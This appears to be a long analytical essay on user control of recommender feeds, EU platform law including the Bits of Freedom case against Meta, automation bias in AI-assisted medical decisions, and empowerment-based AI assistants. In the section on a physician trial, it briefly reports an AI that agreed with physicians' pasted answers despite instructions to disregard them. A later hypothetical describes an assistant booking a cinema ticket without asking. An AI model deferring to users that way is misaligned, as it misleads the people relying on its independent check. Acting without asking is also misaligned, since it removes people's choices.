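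This reply does not apply to every ranker. A useful test is whether the designers would keep a ranking that made people's beliefs about each other more accurate but left them just as hostile. If they would, the ranking is mainly meant to inform, but if they would keep adjusting it until feeling-thermometer ratings rose, they are steering people. It is not entirely clear that the Bluesky feed passes this test, because Kellogg Insight says the algorithm was not told to moderate content, while Northwestern University says the team designed it to make toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely.

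As with Nadia's news feed, this steering would be much easier to justify if people had asked for it. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source recommenders that Bluesky users will be able to choose. Someone tired of political hostility could then pick a feed that shows less of it, and someone who wants to hear the cleaner's anger could pick another.

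## Giving users control of their recommendations

When people can pick their own feed, as they can on Bluesky, any steering is closer to something they asked for. Most platforms offer less control. Users can typically press a button under a post, adjust a few settings or switch to a simpler feed, and these controls affect the ranking in different ways.

### From a button to a different ranker

A "not interested" button gives users the least control, because pressing it only gives the model that predicts their behaviour one more piece of evidence. X's formula multiplies the estimated probability of a user pressing the button by −55.72. Suppose Ben presses it on a post about the congestion charge, and the model's estimate for similar posts rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Each of those posts loses 0.22 points, as much as if Ben had become 31 percentage points less likely to like it.

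That would be a strong effect for one press, but the model has to infer what he objected to. He may be tired of the subject, dislike the author or have seen the post twice already. His other behaviour can also cancel the effect of the press. If he keeps arguing under such posts and his estimated probability of replying rises by five percentage points, a reply weight of 5 adds 0.25 points back to each post's score.

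Topic settings and muted words remove some of the guesswork. The system can raise the score of anything labelled "chess", or delete anything containing a muted phrase before ranking starts. But these settings are imprecise. If Ben mutes "congestion charge", he loses the insults along with the arguments on both sides and the notice of when the charge begins. Settings also go out of date. Someone who ticked "parenting" when her son was born may still get advice on prams when he starts school.

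Instructions in plain language can express what a list of topics can't, such as "show me arguments about the charge, but not people shouting". A language model can estimate how well each candidate fits the request, and the ranking can add this to the usual score:

score = platform's score + λ × fit with the instruction

Piccardi's browser extension has shown that a language model can judge the tone of posts quickly enough to re-rank a live feed. The weak point is λ, the weight given to how well a post fits the user's instructions. Suppose posts are ranked by platform score plus λ times fit. If an angry post has a platform score of 0.9 and a fit of 0.1, while a calm one has a platform score of 0.6 and a fit of 0.9, the calm post ranks first only if λ is above 0.375. A company could set λ at 0.05 and offer an instruction box that does almost nothing, and users would find it hard to tell.

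A feed without profiling doesn't use predictions about the individual. It might show the newest posts from accounts Ben follows, or whatever is most popular in his country. This prevents the company from using his weak moments to keep him scrolling, but also from using his tastes to help him find things. Past recommendations still have some influence on what he sees, because they helped determine whom he follows.

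Users who choose a third-party ranker replace the company's judgement with someone else's. When a Bluesky user opens a custom feed, the app requests a list of posts from the feed operator's server and shows them in the order it receives them. An outside ranker still has to find out what people value, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies that a ranker that learned only from behaviour would repeat the platform's mistakes. Running a ranker also costs money, so a free one may have a sponsor with its own aims. Ben also has to judge the rankers, which is harder than judging posts because he sees only what each one selected.

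### How many people use the controls

There is little public data on how often people use the options for controlling their recommendations. In August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to help it understand this, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026).

On X, about a quarter of the users in Gauthier and colleagues' sample used the chronological feed instead of the default. This suggests that a visible alternative can attract many people, though most stay with the default. Inertia is probably only part of the reason most stay, since the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall.

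People may be more likely to use a control when someone offers it to them. Most participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment on phone use used the limits they were offered, but being offered a limit is very different from having to find a setting behind three menus.

### What EU law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, contains the main rules on user control. Article 27 covers online platforms, meaning services that store and publish material from their users, but exempts small companies. It does not cover a streaming service that shows only its own catalogue.

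Platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must give the most significant criteria for what a user sees and explain their relative importance, but they don't have to publish the weights. They must also describe any options users have for changing the parameters. If there are several ranking options, Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from the section where the ranking appears.

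Article 27 lets a platform offer only one option. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling for each of their recommenders. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess someone, for instance by predicting their interests. A company therefore can't offer an unprofiled home page and leave its video section with only a profiled feed. But the law does not require the unprofiled option to be the default or to work well.

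### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, used these articles to challenge Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered a chronological feed, but the European Audiovisual Observatory explains that it was not prominent and that the apps went back to the profiled feed after the user closed them. Low use of the chronological feed would therefore have revealed little about what people wanted. Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom later sued Meta in Amsterdam, seeking an urgent order before the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October.

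On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of an unprofiled feed on its apps and websites when they moved to another section or closed and reopened the app. Meta also had to make the option directly and easily accessible in several places where it was not, including Facebook's home page and the Reels video sections.

The court reasoned that choosing an unprofiled feed takes a deliberate act, so tapping through to another section can't count as a decision to undo that choice. Fabbri quotes the court as saying that requiring people to choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". The court also considered this contrary to Article 25 of the Act, which prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

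Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The appeal court suspended the orders until the end of the year, so they did not apply during the election. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who had to wait until mid-March while it fixed technical faults.

By then Meta had appealed, but before the hearing it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the Act, so the main question left was urgency. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court also rejected the group's argument about Instagram's design, because the judges thought a small downward arrow beside "For you" showed clearly enough that there was a menu.

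Bits of Freedom had also complained that users lost useful functions when they chose the unprofiled feed. The appeal court did not rule on this because the organisation had attached no claim to it. A platform might therefore preserve a user's choice of the unprofiled feed but still make it unattractive by removing functions.

These were preliminary proceedings, and Meta has said it will contest the alleged breach in a full case. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law but won't reassess the substance. The court had not yet ruled when Fabbri wrote at the end of July 2026. If Meta wins, Dutch users may return to the version used elsewhere in the EU, because the orders cover only the Netherlands.

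Meta has argued that the issue is a matter for the European Commission and other European regulators. By July 2026, the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3). That month, it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of addictive design on Facebook and Instagram, including highly personalised recommendations.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

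Two proposals would go further, but the European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to make them law. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this is the first time "addictive design" has appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would cover every trader with an online interface, not just platforms.

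A blacklist would ban ten practices in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend it without new legislation. These include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The ban on repeated attempts might stop a feed app from asking Ben every week whether he wants his personalised recommendations back.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that Article 17, which covers addictive design, would require services to let users disable features designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use. Examples are autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI. The Commission also listed recommenders steered towards engagement when it consulted the public, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. If regulators read Article 17 that broadly, users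 might be able to switch off engagement ranking.

The draft treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome as a clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A design could therefore be unfair even if people lose only time. Article 29 would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, which should make it harder for companies to hide the off switch. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

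The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission presented on 17 September 2026, would set fixed limits for children instead of relying on them to change a setting. Platforms could not offer accounts to children under 13. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that children aged 13 to 15 could use only "mini accounts" opened through a parent's account, with an hour of screen time a day. The Digital Fairness Act also has some rules for minors, such as a ban on paid loot boxes in games, but leaves age-checking methods to the KIDS Act.

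### Whether the user should have to act

For adults, the main dispute is whether they should have to turn off attention-maximising features themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves people to protect themselves against features that companies deliberately design and test. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, whose confusing and endless requests made people resent the law more than the companies.

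EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposes that features that encourage people to spend time or money stay off until the user turns them on. The DSA Observatory (2026) doubts that rules about individual decisions are enough, because these designs wear people down and shape their goals over time. By June, for example, Nadia did not want to switch anything off, partly because of the app's influence on her.

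Defenders of the off switch can reply that a fixed protective default makes the decision for adults. Someone who enjoys autoplay may understand how it works, and has not asked a regulator to choose her settings. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes the consumer protection commissioner, Michael McGrath, presenting the proposal as offering "more choice and control for consumers". CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) urges careful drafting because potentially addictive features also have positive aspects. *Digital fairness* (2025), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, opposes a new law altogether, arguing that existing rules already cover such features.

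The objection that designers shouldn't decide for adults is weak when users can reverse a default with one tap. Whichever default designers choose, they are deciding for the people who never open the settings. Suppose that 60 of 100 users want autoplay off, 40 want it on, and one in five of each group would change the setting. Turning autoplay off by default would leave 32 people with a setting they don't want, compared with 48 if it were on.

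| Rule | Have autoplay but don't want it | Want autoplay but don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| On by default, with an off switch | 48 | 0 |
| Off by default | 0 | 32 |
| The app asks everyone once | 0 | 0 |

Turning autoplay off by default does better here only because most of these users want it off. If 60 wanted it on, the off switch would do better. The dispute therefore depends partly on what people would choose, and the evidence on that is poor. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. People who answer a consultation and already favour regulation are not typical users.

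Asking every user gives the best result in the table, assuming they all answer and know what they want. But an app with twenty such features would have to ask twenty questions, and many people would tap any answer just to dismiss them. A single question covering all the features would be easier to answer, but it would not suit someone who hates autoplay and likes streaks.

### When people choose agreement

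Control can also reduce the diversity of viewpoints a person sees. The most direct evidence comes from Milli and colleagues, who built a feed of the tweets people said they most wanted. It showed readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. Participants rated tweets in a survey rather than using a control, so real controls might have a larger or smaller effect.

Other kinds of control may have different effects. In Meta's 2020 experiments, people with chronological Facebook feeds saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. They had not chosen those feeds, though, and someone who chooses a chronological feed may also unfollow some accounts.

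The choice of signal matters too. If Ben mutes people whenever a post offends him, he'll probably notice insults to his own side more than those to the other, and end up hearing mostly from people who agree with him. If he instead asks the recommender to show less hostility, it could apply the same standard to both sides. The variant of Milli and colleagues' feed that favoured tweets without hostility suggests that a recommender can do this without showing readers more from their own side.

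Under Helberger's liberal model, Ben is entitled to a feed full of agreement if he wants one, while a participatory recommender would still show him the main opposing views. Third-party rankers don't settle this disagreement, but they change its consequences for the town. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each choose a ranker that suits their politics, each list becomes narrower and the lists differ more from one another. If all three choose the most popular ranker, its designer gains much of the influence over the town's attention that the platform used to have.

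## Decision aids that keep human judgement independent

Someone who dislikes a feed can switch to another, but a radiologist usually has to use whatever software her hospital has bought. She is also meant to reach her own judgement, which is a useful check on the software only if she doesn't make the same mistakes.

Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers. If their errors are independent, the second reader misses 20% of the cancers the first one missed, so both miss only 4%. If the second reader copies the first reader half the time, both miss 12%, the average of 20% when she copies and 4% when she doesn't. Among 1,000 women with cancer, 80 more would be sent home with an all-clear because of the copying. The second reader's overall miss rate is still 20%, so a hospital that measured each reader's miss rate separately wouldn't notice the problem.

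In general, if each reader misses a share p of cancers,

share both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. Copying half the time makes r equal to 0.5. Errors can also be correlated without any copying, since some tumours are hard for anyone to see. But software and radiologists seem to miss partly different cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software gave its highest risk score to about 45% of the cancers that came to light between screenings, after radiologists had not caught them. Many healthy women get the same score, so it is a reason to look again and not a diagnosis.

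### How advice affects judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's output instead of checking it. A person may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or act on a recommendation that is wrong. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, which can happen even to someone who does check. Researchers often measure the influence of advice like this:

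weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist thinks 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the software estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, she has given the software's estimate a weight of 0.5. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible, so this isn't a bias in itself. It becomes a problem when she gives bad advice as much weight as good advice.

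Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. The experts did better overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation, since people rarely give the same estimate twice. Time pressure didn't make the reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

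The effect can be much stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

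Doctors can also trust software too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure and 90% on another, but seeing its results did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics in which the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help were barely distinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its output.

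### Judging before seeing the advice

In the simplest design, people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this with showing the AI's answer first. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs.

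| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. This isn't surprising, because anchoring on the AI's answer raises scores if the AI is usually right, and the trial included no planted errors for independent physicians to catch.

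Answering before seeing the AI's answer took physicians who followed the instructions about 92 seconds longer per case (723 seconds versus 631). They didn't seem to mind, as 98% enjoyed working with the tool. Recording a first answer also shows what the advice changed. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

In this design, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI unexpectedly tended to agree with those answers, although it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Sending the AI only the case would avoid this and still let the physician judge first.

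### Cognitive forcing

Asking people for their judgement before showing them the AI's advice is one example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think a problem through instead of accepting the first answer. Other versions hide the advice until the person asks for it or has waited a while. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

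Buçinca and colleagues made the idea well known among AI researchers in 2021. Their experiment reduced overreliance, but Kornowicz (2024) notes in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that people did not make better decisions than with ordinary explanations. People also tended to dislike the versions that worked best, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

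People can rely less on bad advice without making better decisions. Suppose an aid advises a user on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. At first she accepts 76 of the 80 correct answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 82 questions right: the 76, plus the 6 on which she rejects wrong advice. Cognitive forcing then makes her more sceptical, and she accepts only 70 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones. She still gets 82 right, because she rejects six more wrong answers but also six more correct ones.

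Forcing doesn't always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forms of it failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They worked especially badly for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help most. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Making advice easy to check may therefore help more than making people wait for it.

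### Evidence instead of a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", a decision aid that makes no recommendation. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the others to explore and asks for the evidence for and against each. A doctor might learn that a patient probably has disease A or disease C, then ask for the evidence against A.

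The first tests gave conflicting results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against each option than when given a recommendation. With the evidence, they relied less on the AI, but they also ignored it slightly more often when it would have helped.

Kornowicz found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany used 20 facts, such as age and education, to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The table gives their average error, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and the AI scored 0.178.

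| What participants saw | Error | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error were not statistically significant, but reading the evidence clearly took time. Of the people who had to request it, only 63% requested it for both sides in every case. When asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the strangers, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. The evidence was meant to prompt people to think for themselves, but it may have replaced some of their own thinking.

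This was a hard test of Miller's idea, which is meant for important decisions by people who know the subject. The participants were members of the public guessing strangers' incomes, and they had little expertise to apply. A system that gives no verdict also still influences the decision, because it selects the evidence and can make one option look stronger.

### Showing uncertainty

An aid can also flag advice that may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light was based on ratings from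 three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain from a small change to the screen. But half the recommendations were wrong, so a warning was often justified. If only one in a hundred were wrong, most red lights might be false alarms, and physicians could learn to ignore them. Physicians who rely on the light are also partly trusting other models. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer and has even less reason to check it.

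Showing uncertain advice can also reduce accuracy. Rajpurkar reported that AI helped most when it was confident and the clinician was not, and that uncertain recommendations worsened clinicians' performance. Rajpurkar proposes letting AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's recommendation only when they are unsure.

### The system as a separate reader

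Breast screening can keep judgements independent more directly, because many programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI became a third reader whose results the radiologists could not see. If its risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than two. The drawback is that more cases go to discussion, where the radiologists may still dismiss a cancer that only the AI flagged.

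AI can also replace a radiologist in reading mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same trial, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, though the true difference could be close to zero. The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, which could also be due to chance.

The largest randomised trial used AI in a way that made human judgement less independent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The riskiest mammograms went to two radiologists and the rest, about 90%, went to one. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

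| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. These results are strong evidence that good software can be worth more than a second independent radiologist. But the trial had no group in which radiologists made their own judgement before seeing the AI's marks. Such a group might have done even better, so the trial does not show that independence has no value.

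The size of the medical benefit is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have been discovered before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm.

### Whether people lose the skill

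Independent judgement also depends on people keeping the skill to judge. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Because the software was on only for some dates, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

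Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of these examinations, down from 28.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

Other explanations are possible, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried and the patients different. The fall was larger at the clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.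 Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, no better than the 28.4% doctors achieved before the software arrived. If the software helps at all, something else may have lowered detection for everyone in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

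A Norwegian trial then tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes, not the levels, are comparable with the Polish figures.

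| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after the software was removed. Inexperienced doctors did better with it, but did not clearly learn anything lasting from it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect there may have been a loss of attention that disappears once AI is removed. The Norwegian result isn't conclusive either, because some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and practice over about two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

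The Swedish and Polish results are compatible, because one concerns performance with AI and the other performance without it. Doctors need skill to recognise when the software is wrong, though a hospital whose software never failed might accept some loss of skill in return for finding more cancers. Having doctors read a random sample of cases without the software would give them practice and show the hospital whether they were getting worse.

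### When the system is more accurate than the person

Independent human judgement is hardest to defend when the system is better than the person. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided physicians. Patients like these would have done better if the physicians had passed on the model's answer.

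A person who is less accurate than a decision aid can still help catch its errors. Suppose a clinic has 2,000 yes-or-no cases. The aid is right in 90% of them, the doctor is right in 75%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 600 cases, and the aid is right in 450 of those. The doctor therefore shouldn't overrule the aid whenever they disagree, but the clinic can use the disagreements to choose which cases to examine more closely. If a careful review gets 90% of the 600 right, the clinic decides 540 of them correctly, 90 more than if it had followed the aid.

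| What the clinic does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Follows the doctor | 1,500 |
| Follows the aid | 1,800 |
| Reviews disagreements | 1,890 |
| Reviews disagreements, but the doctor copies the aid half the time | 1,845 |

Copying halves the benefit of the reviews. It also raises the doctor's score from 1,500 to 1,650, so a clinic that judged doctors by individual accuracy would reward them for becoming less useful as a check.

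This benefit shrinks as the aid improves. If the aid were right in 99% of cases, it would disagree with the doctor on 510, and the doctor would be right in only 15 of them. Reviews that were 90% accurate would then add more errors than they removed. If the only purpose of checking is to catch errors, a person should stop checking routine cases once the aid is accurate enough. The doctor's judgement stays useful for longer when she knows something the aid doesn't, such as who will look after a patient at home. It also matters more if every clinic uses the same aid, because one mistake would be repeated everywhere.

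Responsibility is a separate reason for independent judgement. If a doctor has to answer for a decision, it is unfair to give her advice that she has neither the time nor the information to question. She doesn't have to check everything herself, though. Doctors rely on blood tests without repeating the chemistry, and the laboratory answers for the quality of its results. A hospital could similarly take responsibility for choosing and monitoring an accurate aid, but it can't reasonably have the doctor follow the aid and then blame her when it is wrong.

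Neither of these arguments covers choices that depend on a person's own values. For example, a singer with throat cancer might have to choose between an operation that has a 90% chance of curing her but will end her career, and radiotherapy that has an 80% chance of curing her and will probably save her voice. A better aid can make those percentages more accurate, but it can't work out from them how much her voice matters to her.

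Even if an aid correctly predicted a patient's treatment choice from what similar patients chose, acting on that prediction without asking her would fail to treat her as someone entitled to decide. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish this wrong from any damage to her judgement. The same applies when she asks an AI assistant what to do. Miller's design suits this decision better than it suited guessing incomes, because she needs to know what each treatment would mean for her, and no accuracy score can show that she chose wrongly.

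## AI assistants that leave choices to the user

An AI assistant that recommends a treatment to a singer could easily misjudge how much her voice matters to her. Some researchers therefore want assistants to increase a user's empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes a person's actions can bring about. An assistant can do this without guessing what the person wants.

### Measuring choice in bits

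Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, start from a definition that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is what the person does, S′ is the situation that follows, and p(a) is how often she takes each action. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about what will follow, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what she did. The difference, called the mutual information, measures how much her actions determine the result.

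On Saturday, Ana can go swimming, see a film, visit her sister or stay at home. If she picks each equally often and always gets what she picks, H(S′) is log₂ 4 = 2 and H(S′ | A) is 0, so she has 2 − 0 = 2 bits of empowerment. If her assistant buys a cinema ticket without asking and she can't get out of going, only one outcome is left and she has 0 bits, even if she would have chosen the film anyway. If the assistant follows her instructions half the time and otherwise picks one of the four activities at random, she has 0.45 bits.

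The formula takes the maximum because it measures what Ana could do. She may go swimming every Saturday, but she still has 2 bits as long as the other three outcomes are open to her.

The formula also treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. Four screenings of the same film would give Ana 2 bits if the system counted them as different outcomes, although they would hardly be adequate options. The designer therefore has to decide which differences matter, even without knowing Ana's goal.

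### Stopping where the decision begins

Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then write too much, making assumptions the programmer has to find and undo. The researchers' method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part of the code and then stop.

The method trains on finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point, and a language model estimates how likely each following token (a word or part of a word) was, given all the text before it. Suppose the next four tokens had probabilities of 95%, 90%, 95% and 30%. The combined probability was 81% for the first three and 24% for all four. With a cut-off of 80%, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

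Predictability matters for empowerment because a predictable token carries little information about how the program will turn out, so the programmer loses little influence by not typing it. But a variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program's behavior.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 18 people, who each worked on one of two Python problems. Participants spent 25 minutes on the problem alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

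| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |

People evidently preferred the assistant that interrupted them less. From these figures, they accepted an average of about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, so a company that chose by the number of accepted suggestions would have picked the assistant most people liked less. But the cut-off in this study was only about 6%, which would have let the assistant write all four tokens in the example. Pilot participants had tended to prefer that setting, so they may have wanted an assistant that stopped sooner than usual but not at every decision.

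In a larger test with a simulated programmer, Empower nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The simulated programmer was the same language model that had written the training programs, which probably made it easier to predict. But Empower also beat the other assistants when a different model played the programmer, so this predictability can't fully explain the result.

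All the tests used competitive programming problems. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to help with other writing, but I think predictability is a worse guide there to what people are happy to delegate. A model could predict with near certainty that a letter to someone's mother will end with "I love you", but many people would still want to write it themselves. In an essay about the congestion charge, the most predictable next sentence may express the most common opinion.

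### Sharing power between people

An assistant that empowers only its own user has no reason to avoid disempowering everyone else. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, extend the idea to many people. They replace the 2005 formula with one based on goals. For every goal a person might have, the system estimates the chance that she would reach it if she wanted to:

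power = log₂ Σ (chance of reaching the goal)²

Someone who can reach any of four goals for certain has 2 bits, as before. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, counts as 0.

The researchers tried this in a small simulated world where a locked door kept a person from most places she might want to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way, though it had no information about where she was heading.

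Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of conditions. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, as long as the stronger person stays at least as strong. The conditions lead to this formula for a group:

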